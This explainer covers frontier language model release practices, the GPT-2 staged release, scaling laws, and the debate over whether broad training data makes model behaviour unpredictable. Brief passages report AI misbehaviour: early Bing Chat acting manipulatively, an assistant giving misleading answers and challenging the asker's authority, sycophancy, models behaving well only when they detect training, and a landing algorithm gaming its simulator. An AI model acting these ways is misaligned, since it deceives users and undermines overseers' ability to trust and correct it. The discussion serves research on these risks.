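# Public release of frontier language models, and whether broad training data makes their behaviour hard to anticipate

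## What does it mean to release a frontier language model to the public?

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting which fragment of text is likely to come next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on these models, as do software agents that write code or do office work with little supervision. A frontier model is one at or near the highest general capability of its time. A handful of companies build frontier models, and each largely decides for itself when outsiders may use a new one and on what terms.

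People have argued since 2019 over whether to release frontier language models to the public. Critics of release say that a model trained on a vast, mixed body of text acquires abilities and tendencies that its developers did not choose and cannot list in advance, so each release exposes the public to unknown behaviour. Defenders reply that developers can forecast or test for much of this behaviour, that some of it appears only when people use the model, and that withholding a model has drawbacks and dangers of its own. Much of this dispute depends on how companies make these models and what they hand over when they release one.

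### How developers make a language model

The first and broadest stage is pretraining. Developers take a neural network, a mathematical function with millions or billions of adjustable numbers (its parameters, or weights), and run an enormous quantity of text and computer code through it. Software first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position, the network assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The training procedure then adjusts the weights slightly to raise the probability of the token that did come next.

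A language model can learn to translate or do arithmetic without anyone writing rules for those tasks. If its training text includes a French sentence followed by its English version, a model that has picked up some French will predict the English better than one that has not. OpenAI gave this explanation for GPT-2, which learned from 40 gigabytes of text on 8 million web pages, gathered by following links that Reddit users had posted and other users had voted up. *Better language models and their implications* (OpenAI, 2019) argues that such a varied collection already contains demonstrations of many tasks, and reports that GPT-2 had begun to answer questions, summarise and translate without any training aimed at those tasks.

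Post-training is all the training that follows pretraining. A model that has only been pretrained just continues text, and may well continue a question with more questions. Developers therefore finetune it on examples of the behaviour they want and apply reinforcement learning, which rewards outputs that people or automatic checks rate highly and so makes them more likely. Most of a chatbot's manner comes from this stage, including its refusals and its tendency to reason at length before answering. In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), Jakub Pachocki, the company's chief scientist, says that pretraining creates a system with capabilities that are hard to predict, and that later techniques elicit them, meaning that they get the model to show abilities it already has. The argument that broad training data makes a model's behaviour hard to anticipate starts from roughly this view.

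Developers track pretraining with loss, or log-perplexity, which is the model's average error in predicting the next token of text it did not see in training. The error for each token is −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. If a model gave three correct tokens probabilities of 0.8, 0.5 and 0.25, the errors would be 0.22, 0.69 and 1.39, and the loss would be about 0.77. A model that gave every correct token a probability of 1 would have a loss of 0. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss. In this example it is about 2.15, which means the model's uncertainty was equivalent to a choice between slightly more than two equally likely tokens.

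On a sample of OpenAI's own code, Pachocki gives a loss of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, the basis of the first ChatGPT, about 0.91 for GPT-4, and less than 0.8 for recent models. If these losses use natural logarithms, as is usual, the typical probability assigned to the correct token rose from 37 per cent to a little over 45. Over this seemingly modest rise, OpenAI's models went from fluent conversation to what Pachocki calls transformative capabilities in cybersecurity and mathematics. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, written for the evaluation organisation METR, Cotra and Denain (2026) put the fall in loss at about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and about 0.156 a year since.

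Loss doesn't capture every improvement in capability, though. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 differ little on OpenAI's chart despite being almost three years apart, so nearly all of the company's progress in between must have come from post-training and from models that reason step by step. According to Mint's *Explained* (2026), Pachocki acknowledges that step-by-step reasoning raises capability drastically without changing the loss. Loss figures from different companies are also hard to compare because each company splits text into tokens differently. Microsoft could compare its MAI-2 Base model, which scored 0.819, with OpenAI's only because it uses the same tokens and had OpenAI's permission to use the same test data.

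### The forms of release

A developer can open a model to others by degrees. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) distinguishes six levels of access: fully closed, staged, hosted, programmatic, downloadable and fully open. The most important difference for the dispute over public release is how much control the developer keeps afterwards, so the table below arranges the main forms of release by degree of control.

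| Form | Who can use the model | What the developer can still observe | Can the developer withdraw access? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal use | Company staff, sometimes a single team | All use, if the company keeps logs | Yes |
| Restricted access | Outsiders whom the developer selects | Activity on its own servers; little if a partner holds a copy | Yes on its own servers; unreliably for copies |
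| Hosted service | Anyone who opens an account, free or paid | Accounts, requests and answers | Yes, for one user or for everyone |
| Open weights | Anyone with hardware that can run the model | Almost nothing after the download | No |
| Fully open | The same people, who also get the training data and code | Almost nothing after the download | No |

A hosted model can be offered through a chat page or an application programming interface (API). Users of a chat page can do little except type and read. An API lets programmers connect their own software to the model and sometimes finetune it, while the developer still tracks activity and limits the rate of requests. Outsiders can also use an API to learn things its owner has not disclosed. For example, the research collective EleutherAI used one to work out the sizes of OpenAI's GPT-3 models.

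Restricted access is less secure than it seems. Selected users can share screens, passwords or the weights themselves, and Solaiman considers such restrictions unreliable for any model that people can download. In 2022, for instance, Stability AI hosted its image generator Stable Diffusion and planned to release the weights later, but somebody leaked them after 12 days.

"Public release" can mean offering access to a hosted model or publishing the model's weights. If a company finds a dangerous behaviour in a model it hosts, it can add a filter, ban an account or switch the model off, though it cannot undo what people have already done with the answers. It can do none of this once it has published the weights, and people who have a copy can weaken or remove the safety controls. Having a copy also lets independent researchers examine the model far more closely than they could through an API.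 Solaiman sees a standing tension here, since closed models make risks easier to control but leave power with the few firms rich enough to build them.

Staged release, which she counts as a separate level, is perhaps better seen as a way of moving along this scale, with the developer widening access in steps and watching what happens between steps. OpenAI first tried it with GPT-2.

### The dispute over GPT-2

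On 14 February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, but declined to release it. Researchers in the field had usually shared their trained models. OpenAI published only a version less than a tenth of the size and withheld the larger ones, along with the training code and data. It said it feared that people would use the full model to write misleading news, impersonate others online and automate abuse, spam and phishing, or for "other applications we can't yet anticipate". OpenAI called the decision an experiment and said it was not sure the decision was right. It expected that some groups could reproduce the model anyway, but hoped to limit their number at first and give everyone else time to discuss the implications.

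Eric Zelikman, in The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model* (2019), defended OpenAI's decision to withhold the full GPT-2 model. He was worried about astroturfing, the faking of grassroots support. Earlier campaigns were detectable because they posted near-identical comments, whereas GPT-2 could generate endless varied comments in reply to any article. Zelikman conceded that a copy would probably be online within months, and that the governments and corporations with most to gain from misuse could pay for their own. He still thought that researchers should get used to weighing consequences with a model of limited danger before a more dangerous one arrived, and that an open-ended refusal would put more pressure on lawmakers than a fixed delay.

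Many academics scorned OpenAI's decision to withhold the model. In reactions collected by Packt Hub, Anima Anandkumar accused OpenAI of spreading fear and obstructing reproducible science when other groups were doing similar work, and Mark Riedl said that withholding the model inflated its importance while preventing anyone from checking. These complaints are about scientific conduct and do little to settle whether releasing the model would cause harm.

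In *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2*, Howard (2019) considered whether OpenAI should release GPT-2, partly by estimating what it would cost to copy. OpenAI's previous model had taken eight graphics processors a month to train. GPT-2 had about ten times the parameters, so 80 processors might train it in the same time, for about $50,000 in rented computing, or twice that with trial and error. A foreign power trying to sway an election could afford $100,000, but small organisations could not. Howard saw this as a reason for release, because he thought the best defence against machine-written propaganda would come from a broad community with access to the same tools. In favour of withholding the model, he noted that it would give people at least a couple of months' warning, much as computer security researchers help people prepare before publishing a flaw. He concluded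 that he did not know whether OpenAI should release the model.

OpenAI released GPT-2 in steps, with a 355-million-parameter version in May, one of 774 million in August and the full model in November. Meanwhile, four universities and institutes studied the larger versions under agreement. By August, OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, though none had yet published a full-size model. Students at Brown University published a similar one that month, partly to show that they could, so withholding the full model had delayed the release of one like it by roughly half a year. Connor Leahy, at the Technical University of Munich, dropped his plan to publish his own after talking with other researchers.

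The main evidence on misuse is OpenAI's own study, *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019). The researchers monitored public forums with a history of spreading disinformation or organising hate movements. Some people there discussed misusing GPT-2, but most had little technical understanding, and the discussion had declined by mid-May. The researchers found no large-scale misuse and no clear cases of people sharing malicious code. They acknowledged that monitoring forums reveals little about intelligence services or sophisticated criminals, the actors Howard had in mind. They concluded that staged release mainly affects people with low or moderate skill and resources.

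The partners' results were less reassuring. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute finetuned GPT-2 to generate synthetic propaganda for four ideologies, including white supremacy and jihadist Islamism. OpenAI built a detector that caught about 95 per cent of the full model's text, but it had earlier estimated that a usable detector would need at least 99.9 per cent accuracy. A Cornell University survey, in which people rated the credibility of GPT-2's text out of ten, helped persuade OpenAI to release the full model. The 355-million-parameter version scored 6.07, the 774-million version 6.72 and the full model 6.91, so releasing the full model seemed to add little to what anyone could already download. This is an argument from marginal risk, the risk that a release adds beyond what existing models and tools make possible.

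It is hard to say how far GPT-2 vindicates staged release. Misuse may have stayed rare because of the delay, or because the model was too weak to be worth misusing. OpenAI's researchers found that it could not consistently produce convincing messages without a good deal of human oversight. No independent party oversaw the process, either. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models*, a 2021 survey of the field, recommended that outside auditors examine models during a staged release and that a neutral party choose who gets early access, so that auditors need not fear losing access if they report unflattering findings.

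### Release decisions now, and the models on offer

Large developers have since settled into a common routine. While a new model is still in internal use, staff test what it can do when pushed, for instance in attacking computer systems or helping with biological weapons, and how it tends to behave by default. They compare the results with capability thresholds, which are levels of ability that the company has already tied to particular safeguards. Selected outside testers also get early access and report their findings. The company itself then decides whether to release the model, to whom and with which filters, and publishes a system card, its own report on the tests, risks and safeguards. Mowshowitz notes in *AI #197* (2026) that OpenAI produced a system card for its GPT-6.2 models and has agreed to some form of embedded evaluators, outsiders who do their checking within the company.

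In early December 2026, the strongest publicly available models are weeks old. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) dates Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 to 9 November, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon to 10 November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 17 November and Google's Gemini 4 Neon to 18 November. According to Mowshowitz's figures, Fable 5.2 scores 65, Astra 62 and Neon 61 on the index of Artificial Analysis, a firm that combines many benchmark results into one score. Astra ties with Fable on another composite, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Access is broad and fairly cheap. Paying subscribers can use Astra in OpenAI's work and coding tools, according to the Japanese newsletter FORSMILE, in *今週のAIニュース9選* (2026), and programmers pay $8 per million tokens they send and $40 per million they receive.

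All of these are hosted services, and no open-weights model yet matches Fable. Anthropic also sells Claude Mythos 5.2, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards on cybersecurity and biology, chiefly to organisations it has verified. It had already restricted an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, to selected users. Companies have also built models beyond those they offer the public. OpenAI's loss chart includes an internal model that scores better than GPT-6.2. ETV Bharat's *AI Progress 'Astonishing', Driving 'New Renaissance'* (2026) reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, described the company's next class of models to an audience in Las Vegas on 1 December.

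## Why would training on broad data make behaviour hard to foresee?

The argument that broad training data makes a language model's behaviour hard to foresee has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Pretraining rewards a model for predicting the next token and for nothing else. Nobody specifies which abilities it should acquire in order to do so.
2. The training text is too large and too mixed for anyone to read or document in full, so developers cannot work out from the text what the model will learn.
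3. Developers can forecast a model's average loss, but any one skill accounts for a tiny part of that average. A new skill can therefore appear without visibly changing it.
4. Users can give the model any input, and its outputs are just as open-ended, so no set of tests can cover everything it might do.
5. A newly released model will therefore probably have abilities and tendencies that its developers did not choose and do not know about.

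*Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues, 2022) sets out much of this reasoning in four claims. General performance improves smoothly as developers scale up model size, data and computing power together, and fitted formulas called scaling laws predict the improvement in loss. Performance on a specific task can still jump abruptly. Because people can give a model inputs on any subject, a whole area of competence may go unnoticed until somebody asks about it. Even when the input is fixed, the output is hard to predict or control. The researchers, who worked at Anthropic, thought this combination was hazardous because predictable returns encourage companies to build larger models, while the unpredictable details make it hard to anticipate the effects of deploying them.

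### An objective that names no abilities

Computer programs used to do what programmers had spelled out. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* describes a gradual retreat from this, which it calls emergence: training induces behaviour that nobody explicitly constructed. With early machine learning, designers still chose the task, and the system inferred from examples how to perform it. With deep learning, from around 2010, the system also worked out which features of the raw data mattered. Large models trained on broad text then acquired whole functions that nobody had asked for. GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, could take on a new task from a mere description of it in the prompt. OpenAI had neither trained it to do this nor expected it to, and GPT-2 had shown only faint signs of the ability. (Many writers use "emergent ability" more narrowly, for an ability that smaller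 models lack and larger ones have, and whose arrival nobody predicted from the smaller ones.)

Next-token prediction can teach a model skills such as translation and arithmetic because predicting some text requires them. Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023) point out in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* that a model has to do arithmetic to continue "2534 + 7261 =", since memorising every possible sum would be far too inefficient. Less welcome abilities can arise the same way. A model that learns to predict persuasive writing may acquire a general ability to construct arguments, even though nobody trained it to persuade.

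Developers choose which behaviour to reward in post-training, and Bowman (2023), in *Eight Things to Know about Large Language Models*, argues that they have a good deal of control over the values a finished model expresses, but that their methods cannot guarantee appropriate behaviour in every situation. His example is GPT-4, which at first seemed able to teach laypeople to prepare biological weapons, an ability OpenAI had to spend significant effort trying to remove. The argument that broad training data makes behaviour hard to foresee therefore concerns the behaviour that developers failed to notice or could not remove.

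### Training text that nobody has read

*On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender, Gebru and colleagues, 2021) is the classic statement of the problem with the training text itself. The training sets it lists grew from 16 gigabytes for Google's BERT in 2019 to 745 gigabytes for Switch-C two years later. One person reading 250 words a minute without a break would need roughly 700 years to read GPT-3's 570 gigabytes. The paper warns of "documentation debt", which developers incur when they collect a dataset without recording its contents and it grows too large to document afterwards. Researchers who later investigated GPT-2's training text, for instance, found 272,000 documents from unreliable news sites and 63,000 from forums that Reddit had banned.

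Broad data is also less representative than its volume suggests. GPT-2's training data came from pages linked on Reddit, and a 2016 survey found that 67 per cent of Reddit's American users were men and 64 per cent were aged 18 to 29. Attempts to clean the data skew it further. The Colossal Clean Crawled Corpus, a widely used collection of web pages, excludes any page that contained one of about 400 banned words, most of them sexual. Some of those words are ordinary vocabulary in gay communities, so Bender and colleagues expect the filter to have suppressed much of what LGBTQ people write online. OpenAI filtered GPT-3's web data for similarity to text the company already considered good, and nobody measured what else the filter removed.

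Auditing the finished model can only partly make up for this, because auditors have to decide beforehand which groups and kinds of bias to test for, and may miss a group that nobody thought of. *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* proposes budgeting for documentation from the start and collecting no more text than the budget covers.

This evidence mostly concerns prejudice and abusive language, so it better supports the claim that models pick up unforeseen tendencies than the claim that they pick up unforeseen skills. Although nobody can read all the data, people can still learn from it. An automated search produced the count of unreliable documents in GPT-2's data, and researchers have also altered training data to see how a model's behaviour changes.

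### How a smooth average can hide a new skill

Suppose a skill matters for one token in a million. Before a model learns it, the loss on those tokens is 5 nats (the unit of loss when using natural logarithms), so the model gives the correct token a probability of e^−5, or under 1 per cent. After the model learns the skill, the loss on those tokens is 0.05 nats and the probability is about 95 per cent. But the average loss over all tokens falls by only 4.95 divided by a million, or about 0.000005. If the average was 0.8 before, it is now 0.799995, a change that nobody watching it would notice.

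Ganguli and colleagues give the same explanation in words. A single task is a tiny part of everything a model can output, so performance on it can change quickly while overall performance changes smoothly. Their clearest case is three-digit addition. GPT-3 models with fewer than 6 billion parameters were right less than 1 per cent of the time, the 13-billion version 8 per cent, and the 175-billion version 80 per cent. On MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark where guessing scores 25 per cent, versions of DeepMind's Gopher below 6 billion parameters scored under 30 per cent and the 280-billion version scored 60 per cent. In a family of Google models that write code, the share of generated programs that solved a problem rose very little over a hundredfold increase in size, then rose from 6 to 13 per cent between 68 billion and 138 billion parameters.

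These examples are suggestive, but each series has few model sizes. GPT-3's addition score jumped between two models that differed in size more than thirteenfold, so a steep but steady climb would look much the same. Researchers also disagree about whether such jumps are real or come from the way tests are scored. Some specific tasks improve quite regularly. When the Anthropic team asked language models to predict how people would rate films on a five-point scale, the typical error fell smoothly from 1.06 points for the smallest model to 0.94 for the largest. The team extrapolated from this trend to estimate that a model would need 800 trillion parameters to match the best specialised system.

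Michaud and colleagues propose a theory of how a model's average loss could fall smoothly even though it gains individual skills suddenly. They suppose that knowledge comes in discrete units, or skills, each of which a model has either learned or not, and that models learn the most useful skills first. They rank the skills by how often each helps to predict a token, and assume that the frequency of the kth skill is proportional to 1/k^(1+α), where α is positive. They also assume that learning a skill cuts the loss on the tokens that depend on it from b to a. A model with the n most common skills then has an average loss of a, plus (b − a) times the combined frequency of the skills it lacks, which shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/n^α. The average loss therefore falls along a smooth curve of the same form as a scaling law as n grows, although each skill arrives suddenly. If α is 0.4, a model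 needs between five and six times as many skills to halve the part of its loss above a, so each successive halving takes more skills, and each skill has less effect on the average.

To check that this can happen, the researchers trained small neural networks on an artificial problem with 500 subtasks, some far more common than others. In each subtask, the network had to tell whether three particular digits in a 100-digit string of ones and zeros had an odd or even sum. Networks that were larger or trained on more data learned more of the subtasks, roughly in order of frequency. Each subtask went from unsolved to solved quite abruptly, while the average loss fell smoothly.

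The theory also suggests why broader data would bring more surprises. If a skill appears in one passage in a million and a model needs 1,000 examples to learn it, the model will acquire the skill only when the training text reaches about a billion passages. A developer would have to know both how often the skill occurs in the text and how many examples a model needs to foresee it. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026), which also assumes that skills are discrete, adds that training repeatedly on the same text does not create new rare skills, so the amount of distinct text limits what a model can learn.

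Real language models behave less neatly. Michaud's team tracked the loss on individual tokens across EleutherAI's Pythia models, at sizes from 19 million to 6.4 billion parameters. On some tokens the loss dropped at one particular size. On most it improved at several sizes, as if many skills each helped a little, which makes the one-in-a-million example above an extreme case. The theory also has a mathematical problem. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) notes that if the frequency of skills is inversely proportional to their rank, the theory implies that larger models do not improve at all, which is plainly false.

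There is some evidence of hidden jumps in real training, however. Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025), in *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, split a model's overall loss into the losses on groups of similar examples and found breakthroughs that the average had obscured, in synthetic arithmetic and in English text. But according to *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units* (2026), one cannot tell from sudden improvement on a task whether a model has acquired one reusable computation or several partial ones together.

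Bowman compares investing in a larger model to "buying a mystery box", because the company can be confident that it will get valuable new abilities but can say little about which ones. He notes that overall performance on BIG-Bench, a collection of 202 language tasks, tends to improve with model size, while performance on individual tasks may rise gradually, leap, stay level, fluctuate or fall. However, the developer can test the finished model before release and may find abilities that nobody predicted before training. The difficulty of prediction is therefore an argument about public exposure only if testers are also liable to miss things.

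### Open-ended inputs and outputs

GPT-3's ability to learn a task from a handful of examples seems to have been discovered only after training, but before the public had access. Its ability to solve harder problems by writing out its reasoning was discovered several months after OpenAI had deployed it widely. Bowman concludes that no known test or analysis can rule out discoveries like the second, where users find a way to draw out an important behaviour unknown to the developers.

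A model's behaviour is hard to foresee partly because it depends so much on how the prompt is worded. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* reports that GPT-3 became far better at addition when people put commas in the numbers, so a tester who left them out would have underestimated it. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10^47 ten-token prompts, and although nearly all of them are gibberish, there are still far too many sensible ones to test. A failed test is therefore weak evidence that a model lacks an ability.

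Restricting a model to one product does not necessarily restrict its inputs. The makers of AI Dungeon, a text adventure game, finetuned GPT-3 for fantasy role-playing. Players found that they could still get it to discuss any topic with the right inputs, which in effect gave them general access to GPT-3.

To look for unnoticed behaviour in a domain where language models had not been tried, Ganguli and colleagues had them predict whether criminal defendants would reoffend within two years, even though they believe nobody should use a language model for this task. They used records of more than 7,000 people arrested in Broward County, Florida, which the news organisation ProPublica had compiled to investigate COMPAS, a proprietary system that scores defendants for risk. The researchers showed models of various sizes 50 cases with known outcomes, followed by a short description of a new defendant's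 age, sex, charge and criminal record, and asked whether the person would commit another crime.

Accuracy at predicting reoffending rose with model size. The largest model, with 52 billion parameters, reached 63 per cent, compared with 66 per cent for COMPAS. Among people who did not reoffend, the model was 1.5 times as likely to wrongly predict reoffending for Black defendants as for white ones, or 2.21 times as likely when the description included race. The ratio for COMPAS was 1.92, although COMPAS made more of these errors in both groups.

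The researchers attach serious caveats to this experiment. Datasets of this kind contain many errors and measurement biases, so the results reveal little about real courts. No algorithm can satisfy every definition of fairness at once, and comparisons with a proprietary system are bound to be imprecise. An accuracy of 63 per cent is modest, and the model had 50 worked examples to go on. The experiment does show that a general model can perform, however imperfectly, a sensitive task that its makers never had in mind. Anthropic could have tested for this ability at any time, but only if somebody had thought to do so.

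Outputs are also open-ended. When the same researchers asked an assistant built on the 52-billion-parameter model to tell them something offensive, it listed offences that other AI systems had supposedly committed and got some details wrong. When asked whether it was sure, it gave misleading answers and questioned the authority of the person asking.

### Capabilities, dispositions and uses

How strong the argument looks depends on whether it is about a model's capabilities, its dispositions or its uses. A capability is something the model can do when asked, such as three-digit addition. A disposition is something it tends to do without being asked, such as flattering the user. A use is what people do with the model. A developer can predict one of these correctly and be badly wrong about another.

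The point about averages applies mainly to capabilities, because a smooth curve can hide a new skill. Dispositions may be easier to forecast in some cases. Ganguli and colleagues found that the toxicity of their models' text, meaning how rude or disrespectful it was, increased smoothly with model size. That trend was regular enough to plan around.

Other dispositions have surprised developers, though not always because of broad data. Early versions of Microsoft's Bing Chat behaved in bizarre and manipulative ways even though the company had tested it extensively before launch. Bowman suspects that training after pretraining played a part. A capable model can recognise the circumstances in which it is trained, so it may learn to behave well in them and unexpectedly in others. It may also learn to agree with the user's stated opinions, which is known as sycophancy. If he is right, using less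 pretraining text or documenting it better would not by itself solve the problem.

How a model is used depends on people as much as on the model. CLIP, an OpenAI model trained on images and their accompanying text, learned to represent facial features in detail, and people can repurpose it for facial recognition. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* cites CLIP as an example of how hard it may be to constrain or even foresee harmful uses. OpenAI evidently did foresee this use, since its documentation had declared facial recognition out of scope, but stopping it was harder. Even complete knowledge of a model's capabilities would not solve that problem, which is part of the critics' case for withholding models.

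### Is breadth really the cause?

Narrowly trained systems have also surprised their makers by finding unintended ways to do the tasks they were given, so this kind of surprise does not require broad training data. An algorithm for landing aircraft achieved a perfect score by applying enormous forces that exploited a flaw in the simulator. Image classifiers have learned to recognise cows partly by the grass around them, and diagnostic systems have relied on marks that surgeons left on the skin.

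A narrow system's failures stay within its domain. A landing algorithm could crash a plane, but it could not write propaganda or explain how to grow a pathogen. Training on broad data seems to widen the range of possible surprises. It is less clear whether it also makes them more frequent, and some researchers have argued that breadth can make a model steadier.

Sang Michael Xie, Ananya Kumar and five co-authors argue in a chapter of *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* that systems often fail when conditions differ from those in their training data, and that a model trained on more varied data will encounter fewer unfamiliar conditions. Their main example is CLIP. CLIP and a standard image classifier both correctly identified 76 per cent of the pictures in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. But CLIP was 6 percentage points more accurate on a newly collected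 set of similar photographs, and 35 points more accurate on sketches of the same kinds of object. Other researchers had found that broad pretraining helped with satellite images of unfamiliar regions and with language tasks on unfamiliar topics. Pretrained language models could also learn from a few counterexamples to stop using a misleading shortcut.

Xie's group did not think broad training data solved the problem. Even CLIP did badly on satellite images without further training for them, and pretraining on ImageNet barely helped large models with medical images. Broad data can introduce biases of its own, as it did with GPT-3, and a flaw in one general model can reappear in every product built on it. The reasons broad data helped were also poorly understood.

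These results, mostly from image recognition, measure a model's accuracy on a task that somebody has already chosen. They support the view that a broadly trained model will handle a familiar task more reliably in odd conditions. They do not help a developer list the tasks the model can perform, and CLIP, whose accuracy held up unusually well on sketches, could also be used for facial recognition. Bowman sees a similar division in language models. Larger models are better at recognising what their trainers intend, at least on simple tasks, but they are also better at recognising when they are being trained, so their good behaviour in training is a less reliable guide to what they will do elsewhere.

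## Can developers forecast what a larger model will be able to do?

Developers can forecast a larger model's average loss quite accurately before they train it. They have had mixed success forecasting scores on particular tests, and they have no method for predicting an ability that nobody has thought to test for. OpenAI's chief scientist conceded this about his own company's models in a November 2026 essay, which proposed that developers use loss to decide when to stop and catch up on safety.

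### What scaling laws predict

In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and colleagues found that loss falls along a smooth curve as developers add parameters, data or computing power, in some cases over more than seven powers of ten. The formula that researchers quote most often comes from DeepMind, where Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues trained more than 400 models for *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022):

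L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the loss, N the number of parameters and D the number of tokens in the training text. E is the loss that would remain however large the model and its training data were, because no model can predict text perfectly. A/N^α is the extra loss from having too few parameters, and B/D^β is the extra loss from having too little data. The team estimated from its own training runs that E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28.

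DeepMind's Gopher had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens. The formula puts its loss at 1.69 + 0.052 + 0.251, or about 1.99, where the shortage of data (0.251) adds far more than the shortage of parameters (0.052). DeepMind then used about the same computing power to train Chinchilla, with a quarter of the parameters and more than four times the data. The formula puts Chinchilla's loss at 1.69 + 0.083 + 0.163, or about 1.94. Chinchilla was the better model, scoring 67.5 per cent on MMLU against Gopher's 60. But DeepMind could not have predicted from the formula that a 0.06 fall in loss would come with a 7.5-point gain on MMLU.

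The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes a similar forecast. Soon after GPT-4's training began, OpenAI accurately predicted the model's final loss by fitting a curve to models that had used at most a ten-thousandth of the computing power. OpenAI measured the loss on internal code that the company had kept out of the training data.

The constants used in such forecasts apply only to one way of building models, one mixture of training data and one body of test text. They are also hard to estimate precisely. For *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues reconstructed part of DeepMind's data, fitted the same formula and got a floor of 1.82 instead of DeepMind's 1.69.

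### The dispute over sudden jumps

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) collects tasks on which small models did no better than chance while larger ones did well. One was Word in Context, in which a model must judge whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. Even the largest GPT-3 and Chinchilla models scored no better than chance. Google's PaLM, which took more than four times as much computing power to train as Chinchilla, scored above chance. Someone extrapolating from the earlier results would have predicted that PaLM would fail too.

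Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that many of these jumps come from how researchers score the tests. Suppose a correct answer is ten tokens long and earns credit only if every token is right. If the model gets each token right with probability p, independently of the others, it gets the whole answer right with probability p¹⁰.

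| Accuracy on each token | Chance that all ten tokens are right |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.1% |
| 0.8 | 11% |
| 0.9 | 35% |
| 0.99 | 90% |

Suppose each test question has ten independent steps and counts as correct only if the model gets every step right. Raising the model's accuracy on each step from 0.5 to 0.8 is a large improvement, but it raises the test score by only about 11 points. The much smaller improvement from 0.9 to 0.99 raises the score by about 55 points. On a test of 100 questions, the model at 0.5 would probably get nothing right, and developers could easily conclude that it had no ability at all.

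Schaeffer's team tested this on GPT-3 models, which they asked to multiply two-digit numbers and add four-digit ones. When they measured how far each answer was from the correct one, instead of giving credit only for perfect answers, performance improved steadily with model size rather than jumping suddenly. Using larger test sets, they also found that the small models were right slightly more often than chance. Of the emergent abilities that other researchers had claimed on BIG-Bench, they found that more than 92 per cent appeared under just two scoring rules, one that requires an exact match and one that gives credit on a multiple-choice question only if the model rates the correct option most probable.

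All-or-nothing scoring is a good explanation of why many of the published curves look so abrupt, but the abrupt scores are still relevant. A program with one wrong token may not run, so this scoring is realistic for somebody who wants working attack code. It is also stricter on longer tasks. If a task requires 100 correct tokens, an accuracy of 0.99 per token gives a 37 per cent chance of success, and an accuracy of 0.999 gives 90 per cent. A model can therefore go from usually failing to usually succeeding while its accuracy on each token improves by less than a percentage point.

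In principle, a developer could forecast the smooth measure and convert it into a test score, but the conversion magnifies errors. If a developer expects 0.90 on each token of the ten-token answer and the model achieves 0.93, the test score will be 48 per cent instead of the predicted 35.

Multiple-choice tests raise a different difficulty, which Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues examined in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024). A model gets the mark only if it gives the correct option more probability than each of the wrong ones. If its probability for the correct option rises from 0.2 to 0.3 while its probability for one wrong option rises to 0.35, it gets no mark despite improving on the correct option. A forecaster therefore has to predict how much probability the model will give each wrong option, as well as the correct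 one.

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued that much of the evidence for emergent abilities in language models was weak, but they did not claim that such abilities are impossible. A scoring rule that gives partial credit can help a developer forecast an ability only if somebody has chosen a task that tests it. Critics of release worry most about the abilities that nobody has thought to test.

### Forecasts of test scores

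OpenAI's forecast for GPT-4 is still one of the best, because the company recorded it before training finished. The forecast covered HumanEval, a test in which models write short Python programs from descriptions. OpenAI left out the 15 hardest problems, sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty, and predicted GPT-4's performance from models trained with at most a thousandth of the computing power. The predictions were mostly accurate, although GPT-4 did worse than expected on the easiest group. OpenAI chose the test and judged the results itself, and it acknowledges in its report that some abilities remain hard to predict.

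Meta forecast the performance of its largest Llama 3 model in two steps, according to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). It used the amount of computing power spent on training to predict the model's loss on the correct answers to a set of school science questions, then used that loss to predict how many questions the model would get right. The forecast was slightly too low. Bhagia, Liu and colleagues used a similar method in *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders* (2024). Training their small models took 1 per cent as much computing power as training the two models whose performance they wanted to predict, which had 7 billion and 13 billion parameters. The forecasts were within 2 percentage points for both models on four tests, but the average error on four others was 6.9 points.

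*Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), by Du, Zeng and colleagues, examines whether an ability appears at a particular loss. The researchers trained more than 30 models of various sizes and tested them on 12 datasets. Models with the same loss did about equally well, regardless of size. On MMLU and school mathematics problems, scores stayed at chance until the loss fell to about 2.2 and then began to rise, even under scoring rules that gave partial credit. This is evidence that the choice of scoring rule does not explain every jump. A developer who knows the threshold for an ability can predict which future models will cross it, but has to see some models succeed to find that threshold. If every model so far has failed, the results show only that any threshold lies at a lower loss than those models reached.

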